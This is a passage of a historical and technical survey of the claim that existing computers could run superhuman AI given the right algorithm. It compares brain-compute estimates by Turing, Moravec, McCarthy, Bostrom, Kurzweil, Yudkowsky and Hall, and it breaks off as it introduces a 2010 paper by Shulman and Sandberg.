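# The claim that existing computers already suffice for superhuman AI, given the right algorithm

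## What the claim says and how computing power is counted

Since the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers have held that the computers of their own day, or even much older ones, could run a mind more capable than any human's if someone knew how to write the program. Faster chips would help, in their view, but aren't necessary. The best-known defenders of this claim wrote in the 2000s and 2010s and relied on the argument that evolution had left the brain's own algorithms inefficient. AI has since advanced mostly through systems that learn from data on rapidly growing amounts of hardware, so the claim now fits poorly with how people build AI. The dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person. A superhuman AI does that work better than people do.

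People who say that existing computers suffice may mean any of three things. The mildest is that the largest computers in the world could run a superhuman AI. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, says this of the ten fastest supercomputers. It starts from an estimate that a computer could emulate a human brain at about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of them a machine performs each second.) The essay triples that estimate and assumes that a program would use the hardware more flexibly than neurons do. It also treats it as almost certain that a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 25,000 FLOP/s, could not run such a program. The tripled estimate is 2.4 × 10¹² times the Commodore's speed, a gap of just over twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten),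 which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about where the threshold is.

A much bolder version is that an ordinary computer, or even one that is decades old, would be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligent programmer could probably fit a human-equivalent mind onto an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes defends a weaker claim about a single gaming graphics card from 2022.

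The strongest version adds that such a computer could also produce the mind, either by training it or by helping researchers search for the algorithm.

### Running, training and discovery

Running compute is the computation a finished AI system needs to run. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a system by having it learn from data. Discovery compute is the computation researchers use for experiments before they find a workable algorithm.

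Running compute is a rate and training compute is a total, so a slow machine can complete a large training run by taking longer. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP lasts 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years. A slow machine can also run a large program slowly, so a claim about running compute means little without a stated speed for the program. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both specify a mind that thinks about as fast as a person.

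A computer can be fast enough to run a model but far too slow to train it. The LessWrong essay gives the example of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer of 2011, which had 16 TiB of memory and a speed of 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The essay's author notes that Google trained LaMDA, a language model, for 57.7 days at 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and concludes that Watson could have done the same in under a year. But that rate is for a single chip and Google used 1,024, so at Watson's speed the training would have taken more than a century. Running LaMDA requires much less computation. The model has 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At four bytes each they fill about 550 GB, so Watson's memory could hold some thirty copies. Each word fragment the model writes takes roughly two operations per parameter, so Watson's nominal speed would allow almost 300 fragments a second.

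It is unclear whether all AI must have such a gap. Byrnes points out that raising a competent engineer takes about twenty years, so a brain's "training" takes about twenty times as much computation as one year of the adult's work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. The two figures differ by about seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes admits that he has no good explanation. The ratio matters a great deal for the most demanding version of the claim, because a computer only just fast enough to run an AI would need twenty years to train it at the human ratio and several hundred million years at Karnofsky's.

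The human figure also leaves out evolution, which built the learning machinery that a child starts with. That long search is more like discovering an algorithm than training one. Some people think evolution gave the brain the equivalent of millions of lifetimes of tuning, in which case researchers may have a very large search ahead of them. Byrnes mostly rejects this. He expects that a small team of programmers could work out the necessary details by trial and error. He also remarks that people run far more experiments on small clusters of computers than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might well find the algorithm first. Nobody can settle the question from the size of the final program, since a program that fits on a small computer may have taken decades of experiments on large ones to develop.

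### Possibility and prediction

The claim that a suitable program exists is a mathematical one. It means that at least one of the strings of ones and zeros that fit into a given machine would behave like a very capable mind. Whether people will find that program before hardware has grown much further is a forecast about research. The program could exist even if the forecast is wrong, and Yudkowsky's remarks do not imply that anyone will write it soon. His statement about the 286 assumes a superintelligent author. For human programmers, he names a home computer from 1995 as the point where their ingenuity might level off, and he does not know whether getting close to it would take nearer a hundred years or a thousand.

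Byrnes asks about a stage in between: how much computing power a human-level AI needs about three years after the method has become widely known, when engineers have had time to remove the waste. He considers the objection that only the very first such systems matter, and that these will be so wasteful that they barely run on the largest cluster available. He doubts the premise, for the reason about small clusters, and thinks the later, more efficient systems would need attention anyway. But the objection does show that the computing power AGI needs depends on whether one means the first program that works, the program a few years later or the best program possible.

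Evidence often bears on only one side of this distinction. The LessWrong essay judges the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, to be reasonably safe from an accidental AGI. People have had the machine for nearly half a century, and practically every programmer has had as much power on a desk since about 2000, yet no AGI has appeared. This is decent evidence about what programmers stumble upon but weak evidence about what a Cray-1 could run, because programmers may have missed the right program.

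### What a FLOP/s figure means

Engineers either calculate or measure a machine's FLOP/s. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, shows the calculation for the Cray Y-MP/8. Each of its eight processors can finish one addition and one multiplication every 6 nanoseconds, or 333 million FLOP/s, for a total of 2,667 million. This total is the theoretical peak, which manufacturers like to cite and no program will exceed.

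To measure a computer's speed, the tester times it solving a system of *n* linear equations, which counts as 2*n*³/3 + 2*n*² operations, and divides that count by the time taken. A thousand equations take about 670 million operations. The Cray-1S has a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s. It reached 110 million on a thousand equations with hand-tuned software, and 27 million on a hundred equations with the standard program. Its peak is therefore about six times its speed with the standard program. Dongarra warns readers not to judge a computer's overall performance by how fast it solves linear equations.

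A computer's FLOP/s figure also depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*, a page from the US Department of Energy, defines FLOP/s in double precision (64-bit numbers). For its RTX 4090 graphics card, NVIDIA lists a peak of 82.6 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and 661 trillion on 8-bit ones. Many neural networks can use lower-precision numbers, which are generally too coarse for weapons physics.

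The speed of older machines is often given in instructions per second instead of FLOP/s. An instruction can add two whole numbers, copy a value or jump to another part of the program. The 286 had no circuits for decimal arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *The Intel 286 CPU was introduced on this day in 1982* mentions the optional 80287 coprocessor that owners could add for such work. Without the coprocessor, a single FLOP takes many instructions, so a 286's FLOP/s is well below its instruction rate. The reverse is true of recent chips, because one instruction can start many operations at once.

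The machines below serve as reference points.

| Machine | Year | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 286 at 6 MHz | 1982 | about 10⁶ instructions per second | up to 16 MB |
| Home computer (90 MHz Pentium) | 1995 | at most about 9 × 10⁷ FLOP/s (estimate) | about 10 MB (typical) |
| Roadrunner supercomputer | 2008 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, measured, 64-bit | 98 TB |
| One RTX 4090 graphics card | 2022 | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, peak, 32-bit | 24 GB |
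| 100,000 such cards, standing in for a large AI data centre of 2026 | – | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, peak, 32-bit | 2.4 million GB |

Some rows are more reliable than others. For the 286, *Intel 80286 microprocessor* (2009), a blog post, gives 0.9 million instructions per second at 6 MHz, but also an average of 0.21 instructions per clock tick, which would make nearly 1.3 million, so the figure is only precise enough to give as "about a million". The home computer of 1995 could be any of many models. The Pentium is a guess from the LessWrong essay, and its speed in the table assumes one operation per clock tick. The Roadrunner figures are well sourced. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner*, a factsheet from the machine's owner, gives the measured speed and the memory, and TOP500's *TOP 10 Sites for June 2008* (2008) lists the same speed beside a theoretical peak of 1.38 × 10¹⁵. The last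 row is plain multiplication and only indicates scale, since operators of large AI data centres use specialised chips rather than gaming cards.

### Memory and bandwidth

In the table, one graphics card has about a twelfth of Roadrunner's speed (at lower precision) and about one four-thousandth of its memory. A comparison in FLOP/s alone omits the difference in memory, which can determine whether a program runs at all.

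Memory is the space in which a computer keeps a program and the information it uses. A better algorithm can make up for only a small shortage of memory. The LessWrong essay cites a list of ten thousand common English words that takes up 75,880 bytes. A Commodore 64 has 65,536 bytes of memory, so the list does not fit without compression, and storing the words' meanings would take even more space. Running the program for longer does not help either, unless the machine has a disk, which acts as slow additional memory.

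Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can fetch data from memory. The RTX 4090 can fetch 1,008 GB per second, or 252 billion 32-bit numbers at four bytes each. A program that multiplies each number once and adds the result to a running total therefore performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than one per cent of the card's peak. To come near the peak, a program must use each number many times before fetching another. Jacob Cannell, quoted by Byrnes, writes that graphics chips of about 2022 could perform on the order of a thousand low-precision operations for every byte they fetched, whereas the ratio had been near one for much of the earlier history of processors. An algorithm that keeps consulting a large store of knowledge and does little with each item would leave most of such a chip's computing power unused.

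### Simulating a machine and doing its job

A program can also waste computing power by simulating another machine in needless detail. Byrnes gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip doing the multiplication, tracking how thousands of transistors and wires affect one another from moment to moment. The simulation gives the same answer but is slower by orders of magnitude.

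His other example comes from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at about 3 MHz. An emulator is a program that imitates such a console so that its games run on a different computer. One programmer who tried to write a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to make it run as fast as the console on a 3 GHz PC, with a clock a thousand times as fast. Yet in the 1990s people had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs with less exact emulators. At the extreme, a program that simulates every transistor of very old games could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at normal speed on the fastest computer available in 2011.

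The emulators that needed less computing power had faults. mGBA's *Emulation Accuracy* (2017), from the makers of another emulator, calls one of them, ZSNES, "wildly inaccurate", although it ran most popular games well enough that many people saw no need for better. Some games did not work on it at all. According to Byrnes, such emulators generally needed patches for particular games. Even this rough emulation needed a processor with a clock speed about eight times the console's.

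The same choice arises with the brain. A simulation estimate is the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) at a chosen level of detail. A functional estimate is the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks as well as it does them, by any method. If neurons resemble the calculator's transistors, the functional figure could be far lower, and defenders of the claim rely on this. The size of the reduction is much harder to establish for the brain than for a Super Nintendo. An emulator's author knows what the console does and can check within minutes whether a game still plays, but nobody can yet say which details of a neuron a program may safely leave out. Byrnes is comfortable dividing the simulation figure by perhaps a hundred, but says he gives no justification for the number.

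## 1950 to 2008: estimates of the brain's computing power, and McCarthy's dissent

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made one of the earliest estimates of what a thinking machine would need. His test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play it well, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 MB, about eight times the most memory an Intel 286 could use. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and thought that higher thinking used only a very small part of this capacity and that most of the rest probably stored visual impressions.

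He also thought that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough. The parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves, and he treated this as a margin of safety. But this compares one part with one cell. A brain has many billions of cells working at the same time, so a processor that takes one step at a time is still far slower than all of them together, even if it is a thousand times as fast as a single neuron. Storage was also short, since engineers of the day could practicably build only about 10⁷ digits. Turing expected engineers to make further advances, but he called the problem "mainly one of programming".

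Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. This comes to about 10⁹ digits if they work every day of the year, so he seems to have imagined people filling the whole store by hand. As a quicker way, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain has little built-in mechanism, and guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. Researchers would have to try one child program after another, a search he compared to evolution. He hoped it would go faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a suitable change. Turing therefore considered how to find and train the program as well as run it, but his figures for storage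 and speed cover only running it.

### Moravec's million-fold gap and McCarthy's reply

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was a doctoral student working on computer vision at Stanford. His laboratory had a PDP-10, a mainframe that executed just under a million instructions per second, which he thought hopelessly slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated how much more computing power human vision would require. He supposed that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as edge detection, to each million-point image and handles ten images a second, for a total of 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec then conceded that a program need not apply every operation to all of every image, and reduced the requirement to 100,000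 PDP-10s.

For the whole brain he used a different method. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to change about once every millisecond, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. By the same measure, the PDP-10's rate was at most about 10⁷ bits per second, and he put the gap at a factor of roughly a million.

Moravec presumed that physics allows something equivalent to a human being but vastly smaller and more efficient, which evolution had lacked the time and space to develop. But he argued that AI would progress faster with more computing power. Early aircraft designers had made faster progress once they had powerful engines, because they could fly a poor aeroplane and then improve it. He thought AI researchers knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems, but were wasting years on methods that needed less computing power and might not exist. Faster computers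 would let them try rival schemes and see which worked. He expected the missing power to cost about a million dollars within ten years.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful. He thought the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power.

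McCarthy called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". If the method were known and only speed were missing, he argued, someone should have been able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture of a million points in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model, the KL-10, would take only about nine hours. This is a strong objection to Moravec's claim that the methods already existed. It is weaker against his argument about experiments, since a researcher who has to wait two days for each picture will not try many ideas.

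McCarthy still held this view three decades later. In his FAQ *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, revised on 12 November 2007, he gives his opinion that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" and that people lacked the knowledge to program them (McCarthy, 2007). He does not specify a model. Thirty years earlier was 1977, so he may have meant machines like the PDP-10, but the Cray-1 also existed by then, with a peak rate more than a hundred times the PDP-10's instruction rate.

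McCarthy argues that when people beat computers at a task, or a computer needs a great deal of computation to equal them, the programmers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He gives the example of Go, which computers still played very badly in 2007. Human players divide a Go position into smaller ones, study each and then consider how they interact. They do the same in chess, but chess programs treated the position as a whole. According to McCarthy, the programs made up for this with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

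It is unclear how to measure the human side of this comparison. A chess player consciously considers few positions, but the brain may do an enormous amount of unnoticed work to pick them out. The example is a reason to expect better chess programs, but it is much weaker evidence that a computer of 1977 could have done everything Kasparov's brain was doing. McCarthy gives no figure for the computation that intelligence needs, so nobody can check his claim as they can Moravec's.

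### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec later replaced his guess about the visual system with a more careful calculation. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do something similar. He used this method in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and set it out in full in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

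The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image and indicates differences in light across the patch or over time. Moravec counts each signal as one detection of an edge or a movement. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, and a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for a comparable detection. The rest is multiplication:

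- 10⁶ detections per image × 10 images per second = 10⁷ detections per second
- 10⁷ detections per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina
- 10⁹ instructions per second × 100,000 (how many times larger the brain is) = 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain

The figure for the retina is fairly reliable, because it comes from programs that people had written and timed. The last multiplication, which scales the retina up to the whole brain, is much less reliable. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay that repeats the estimate, calls it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Moravec gives the retina's size as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is therefore at least 30,000 times as large, but his factor of 100,000 requires a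 retina of only 0.015 cubic centimetres.

Scaling by neuron count gives a different estimate. The 1998 paper lists 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would put the brain at 10¹² instructions per second. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he scaled by neuron count in *Mind Children* and got 10¹³. He switched to volume for the later estimate because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. That is a sensible reason, but a larger neuron doesn't necessarily do proportionally more useful work.

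A rate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows about 1,000 for each of the brain's neurons. Moravec admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is functional, because it assumes very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose machine running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and says that the close match between the two players supports the estimate. But he has no separate measurement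 of Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina calculation had come out ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible. McCarthy would also say that Deep Blue's figure reflects a wasteful program.

Moravec's estimate for memory is much further from Turing's. He allows one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about 800,000 times what Turing thought the imitation game required. But Turing was estimating only the storage needed for a good typed conversation, which he thought used little of the brain's capacity, while Moravec's figure covers the whole brain.

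Moravec distinguished between training a robot and running one. He imagined that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, would process the training data and distil the results into efficient programs, which the manufacturer would copy into many robots. His estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second covers only running the robot. On this plan, the factory might need 10¹⁷ for training.

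### Thirty years at a million instructions per second

Moravec used his estimates to explain why AI had made such slow progress. Computers became about a hundred thousand times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but those used by AI researchers stayed at around 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), which by his estimate barely matches an insect's nervous system. In the 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in the world. Then military funding declined, and for most of the 1970s researchers made do with PDP-10s. In the 1980s they bought 1-MIPS machines, whose price fell from $100,000 to $10,000, so more researchers got computers but the computers were not much faster.

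Moravec also attributed the field's continued use of small computers partly to habit and "a lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough". McCarthy held this opinion.

From 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In Moravec's examples from robot vision, a program could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Throughout the slump, computer companies lent their best machines to computer chess, which improved steadily while the rest of the field did not. But chess suits brute force unusually well, so the same machines might not have helped as much with language or common sense.

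Better methods arrived in the same years as faster computers, so it is hard to attribute the progress to either one alone. Programs that read print on 10-MIPS machines used hand-built letter detectors, and at 100 MIPS they began to learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. J. Storrs Hall, who writes about the future of AI, argues in a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute that slow machines also biased researchers towards algorithms that ran quickly on them, and that researchers put a huge amount of effort into optimising methods before anyone had one that worked. If he is right, the slump is weak evidence about what a 1-MIPS computer could run, because the people who had one may have been working on the wrong algorithms.

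In one area, researchers eventually produced the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for. By 1998, some programs could find three-dimensional objects in clutter in about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. Moravec says 10,000 MIPS would be enough for the task, which would cut the hour to under four seconds, so the existing method needed only a faster computer.

Moravec's most direct answer to McCarthy's side is in *ripples and puddles*. He grants that the idea that existing hardware is sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning", but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. A 1-MIPS computer receiving one megabyte per second could execute only one instruction per byte. This is a serious problem for a robot, and McCarthy had himself qualified human-level vision with a "perhaps". The problem hardly affects a machine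 that only exchanges typed messages, as in Turing's game.

In 1998 Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030. The RTX 4090 graphics card of 2022 falls only slightly short of that at its peak, if one counts a FLOP as an instruction. Yudkowsky later objected to forecasting AI from growth in computing power, arguing that the amount a mind needs depends on how much its builders know.

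### Counting synapses instead of functions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as his lower estimate and 10¹⁷ as his higher one. For the higher figure, he multiplied the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 synapses per neuron, about 100 signals per second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. The higher figure is a simulation estimate, because it counts every signal whether or not the brain's work depends on it.

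Bostrom thought the true requirement could not be much above 10¹⁷ but might be far below it. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need that redundancy. He also saw no reason for the retina to be more redundant than the rest of the brain. Evolution has presumably optimised a basic task like edge detection better than abstract thought, so scaling up from the retina may even overestimate what the rest of the brain requires.

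But to get down to 10¹⁴, programmers must work out which signals a program can leave out, and replace each group of about a thousand neurons with something that does the same job but needs less computation. Bostrom points out that they may learn how to do this only by first simulating a whole brain. In that case the efficient version would come after human-level AI and could not be the way to reach it.

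Bostrom also concluded that AI could not possibly have succeeded in the 1970s, because the hardware was too weak. The retina calculation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Moravec worked out how much power a machine would need if it did everything about as efficiently as the robot-vision programs of his day, and a better method could need less. Bostrom says that very advanced optimisation might bring the requirement below 10¹⁴, though he expected the first human-level systems to need at least that much. To refute McCarthy, he would have to show that no program could achieve human-level AI on a PDP-10, and neither he nor Moravec tried to.

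By 2005 the world's fastest supercomputer, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In a postscript from that year, Bostrom notes that this exceeds Moravec's estimate and that general AI seems to have had no dramatic breakthrough. This fits the view of McCarthy, who had always said that the missing part was the program. It counts only slightly against Moravec, because supercomputers of that size were not available for robotics, and since the mid-1980s he had thought it unlikely that AI researchers would get one.

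In the same postscript, Bostrom gives a still higher estimate for simulating the brain, based on the Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute had just launched. The project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer with 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, including each neuron's shape and the channels through which charged atoms enter and leave it. Bostrom scales this up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for the whole brain. His result corresponds to 10¹⁰ neurons, and would be ten times as high with the 10¹¹ in his original paper. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), he and Anders Sandberg also gave estimates that rise with the amount of detail simulated.

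The futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second lies between Moravec's and Bostrom's higher figures. It is for emulating the brain's function without simulating every neuron. In his Foresight Institute post, Hall also attributes 10¹⁶ to Kurzweil, but describes it as the power to simulate the brain neuron by neuron. He multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10,000 connections and 100 firings a second, then divides by ten because these numbers are upper limits and the brain does not run at full capacity all the time. The figure is therefore ambiguous unless the kind of estimate is specified. Kurzweil did not think the hardware would be enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page of notes on his 2005 book, quotes him as calling it "necessary but not sufficient", with the software even more critical.

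Hall's post mentions another dissenter, Marvin Minsky, also a founder of AI, who kept insisting that existing computers had enough power. Hall represents this view with his own figure of 10¹¹ operations per second, the speed of a top-end PC in 2007.

McCarthy's position is well outside this range. The PDP-10 ran about a million instructions per second, a hundred millionth of Moravec's 10¹⁴. A program that needed Moravec's figure would take more than three years on such a machine to do what a brain does in one second. To run a mind at human speed on a PDP-10, programmers would have to find methods a hundred million times as efficient as Moravec assumed. Functional and simulation estimates differ by much less, about five orders of magnitude between Moravec's later figure and the Blue Brain one.

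| Estimate | Kind | Operations per second | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, scaled by neuron count | functional | 10¹³ | an average brain neuron needs no more computation than one in the retina |
| Moravec, scaled by volume | functional | 10¹⁴ | brain tissue needs as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina |
| Kurzweil | functional | 10¹⁶ | programmers can copy the brain's main principles without simulating every neuron |
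| Bostrom, from synapse counts | simulation | 10¹⁷ | every signal counts, but a simplified neuron is good enough |
| Bostrom, from the Blue Brain plan | simulation | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | each neuron's shape and ion channels have to be included |

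## 2000 to 2014: how the claim was stated, and what was said to follow

McCarthy did not say which computer he thought was fast enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more specific in February 1999, when a member of a mailing list asked whether the hardware of the day could support an AI that improves itself. In *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?* (SI stands for superintelligence), Yudkowsky (1999) answered yes, "in the literal sense of the question", assuming he controlled all the hardware on the planet and had enough time to write the software. More realistically, he thought he would need a substantial part of the Internet and networking software, which did not yet exist, to make it work as one parallel processor. He thought smaller machines would be enough later, with a Beowulf cluster (a set of ordinary computers linked together) sufficing in 2010 and a single supercomputer in 2020 at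 the earliest.

The dates are for what he called a "seed AI", a program much less intelligent than a person but able to improve itself, including its ability to make improvements. He required even more hardware than the mildest version of the claim, which needs only the world's largest computers. But he also expected the machine to do part of the work of designing a stronger mind, as in the strongest version.

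### From the Internet to a midsize cluster

Yudkowsky's next major statement on the subject was *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), a long theory of how minds work that he finished in 2002 and published as a book chapter in 2007. It does not claim that existing computers were fast enough. It counts each signal at a synapse as roughly one FLOP and concludes that a human has far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the time, and perhaps millions or hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a personal computer. Its figures of 10¹⁴ synapses and at most 200 signals a second each give 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is ten million times the speed of a 2 GHz computer that performs one operation per clock tick.

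The paper contains the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's later, bolder statement. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in one second takes fewer than 200 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A 2 GHz processor can take ten million times as many sequential steps per second as a neuron, but it does only a few things at a time. Yudkowsky suggests that a programmer could look for methods that suit the processor instead of copying those that suit the brain.

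Yudkowsky's example is memory. The brain might find a relevant memory by simultaneously comparing the present situation with everything it has stored. If that takes one comparison at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a 2 GHz processor making one comparison per tick would need about 14 hours for a single search. Yudkowsky proposes "fuzzy hashing" as an alternative. The program would calculate a short code from each memory, so that similar memories usually get the same code, and then look only at memories that share the present situation's code. If the calculation took a thousand sequential steps, neurons would need five seconds and the processor half a microsecond.

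Nobody had such a method that worked as well as human memory, and Yudkowsky did not claim to have one. He called this route "much scarier" than copying the brain's method efficiently, and said it was even less certain to succeed. The resulting AI might often miss connections that are obvious to a person and have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

In a mailing-list post, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that many of his opinions had changed since the 2002 paper. By the end of 2008 he suspected that much less hardware would be enough. He was then debating the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.) In a post from early December, Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected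 a correctly designed "midsize computer cluster" could do high-grade thinking at a much faster serial speed than a human, possibly even with less total computing power than a brain.

A cluster is roughly the machine he had forecast for 2010. But in 1999 he had expected that machine to run a seed AI far below human level, and now he expected high-grade thinking at more than human speed. He was fairly cautious, writing "I suspect" and giving neither a FLOP/s figure nor the size of a midsize cluster. His statement falls between the mild and bold versions of the claim, and it covers only running the mind. He added that nobody understood how to use the existing hardware efficiently for intelligent thinking.

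Yudkowsky's main support was the "hundred-step rule" from computational neuroscience, which holds that any real-time mental process has to finish in under about a hundred sequential steps. He suspected that the brain's parallel activity mostly looked up stored results, to make up for the brain's slowness. The rule doesn't establish this, because it limits only the number of sequential steps, and a step involving billions of neurons could still contain an enormous amount of useful work. His other reasons came from what evolution can and cannot design.

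### Hall and the price of graphics cards

J. Storrs Hall reached a similar position by watching prices. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, his best guess was that an AI would need about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, a figure between Moravec's two estimates. He expected a computer of that speed to cost $1,000 in about 2020. In 2009 he wrote in his post for the Foresight Institute that graphics cards had improved faster than he had expected. About $500 now bought a couple of trillion FLOP/s, which in his view put a Moravec-level machine "within reach of a hobbyist". By his figures, the hobbyist would need to spend about sixteen times that amount, or $8,000.

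Hall said a home-built supercomputer of this kind was fast enough that he would be happy to try to implement an AI on it, but he did not claim to know how to program it.

Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a post from about the same time that is probably also Hall's, estimates the price more carefully. It accepts Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a reasonable upper limit for matching the brain's work and takes a tenth of that as the lower limit. Graphics processors then cost about $2,500 per trillion operations per second, including a system with enough memory and storage to use them, so the hardware for a human-level mind would cost between $25,000 and $250,000. At this price, Hall's own figure comes to about $80,000, ten times the cost of the consumer cards, so whether a hobbyist could afford the machine depends a lot on what it needs besides fast arithmetic.

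The post also argues that the brain's "extravagant computing resources" are needed for learning, especially learning to create and use new concepts. In its author's view, programmers could already make a machine do most of the things people do, given enough effort on each. Squirrels are very agile and learn to get around obstacles, but they have much smaller brains and don't form new concepts. He therefore expected AIs with a fixed set of skills to run on very cheap hardware, and AIs that innovate to be more expensive. This qualification is useful because a mind that keeps learning while it works needs compute for learning as well as for using the skills it already has.

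The table below compares these statements, together with Minsky's.

| Statement | Machine | What it would run | Version of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | a large part of the Internet | a self-improving AI, at first far below human level | mild about hardware, but the machine also helps to design the mind |
| Minsky, reported by Hall in 2007 | current computers, not specified | AI | unclear |
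| Yudkowsky, 2008 | a midsize cluster | high-grade thinking, faster than a human's | between mild and bold, running only |
| Hall, 2009 (Foresight Institute) | a home-built machine with graphics cards | an AI that needs about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second | bold, running only |
| *Early retirement* (Foresight Institute) | graphics processors costing $25,000 to $250,000 | human-level thought | between mild and bold, running only |

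The statements in the table all refer to machines that were current at the time. McCarthy had already said that thirty-year-old computers would suffice, and Yudkowsky's remark about the Intel 286 came later. Neither Hall nor Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 and 2009 that a cluster or a home-built machine could train a mind from nothing or find the right algorithm.

### If software is the obstacle

In October 2010 Carl Shulman, who had taken part in the 2008 debate, and Anders Sandberg presented a paper at a conference in Munich. They used the word "singularity" for the arrival of AI that rapidly goes on to exceed human intelligence. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, begin with an argument that they attribute to Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge:

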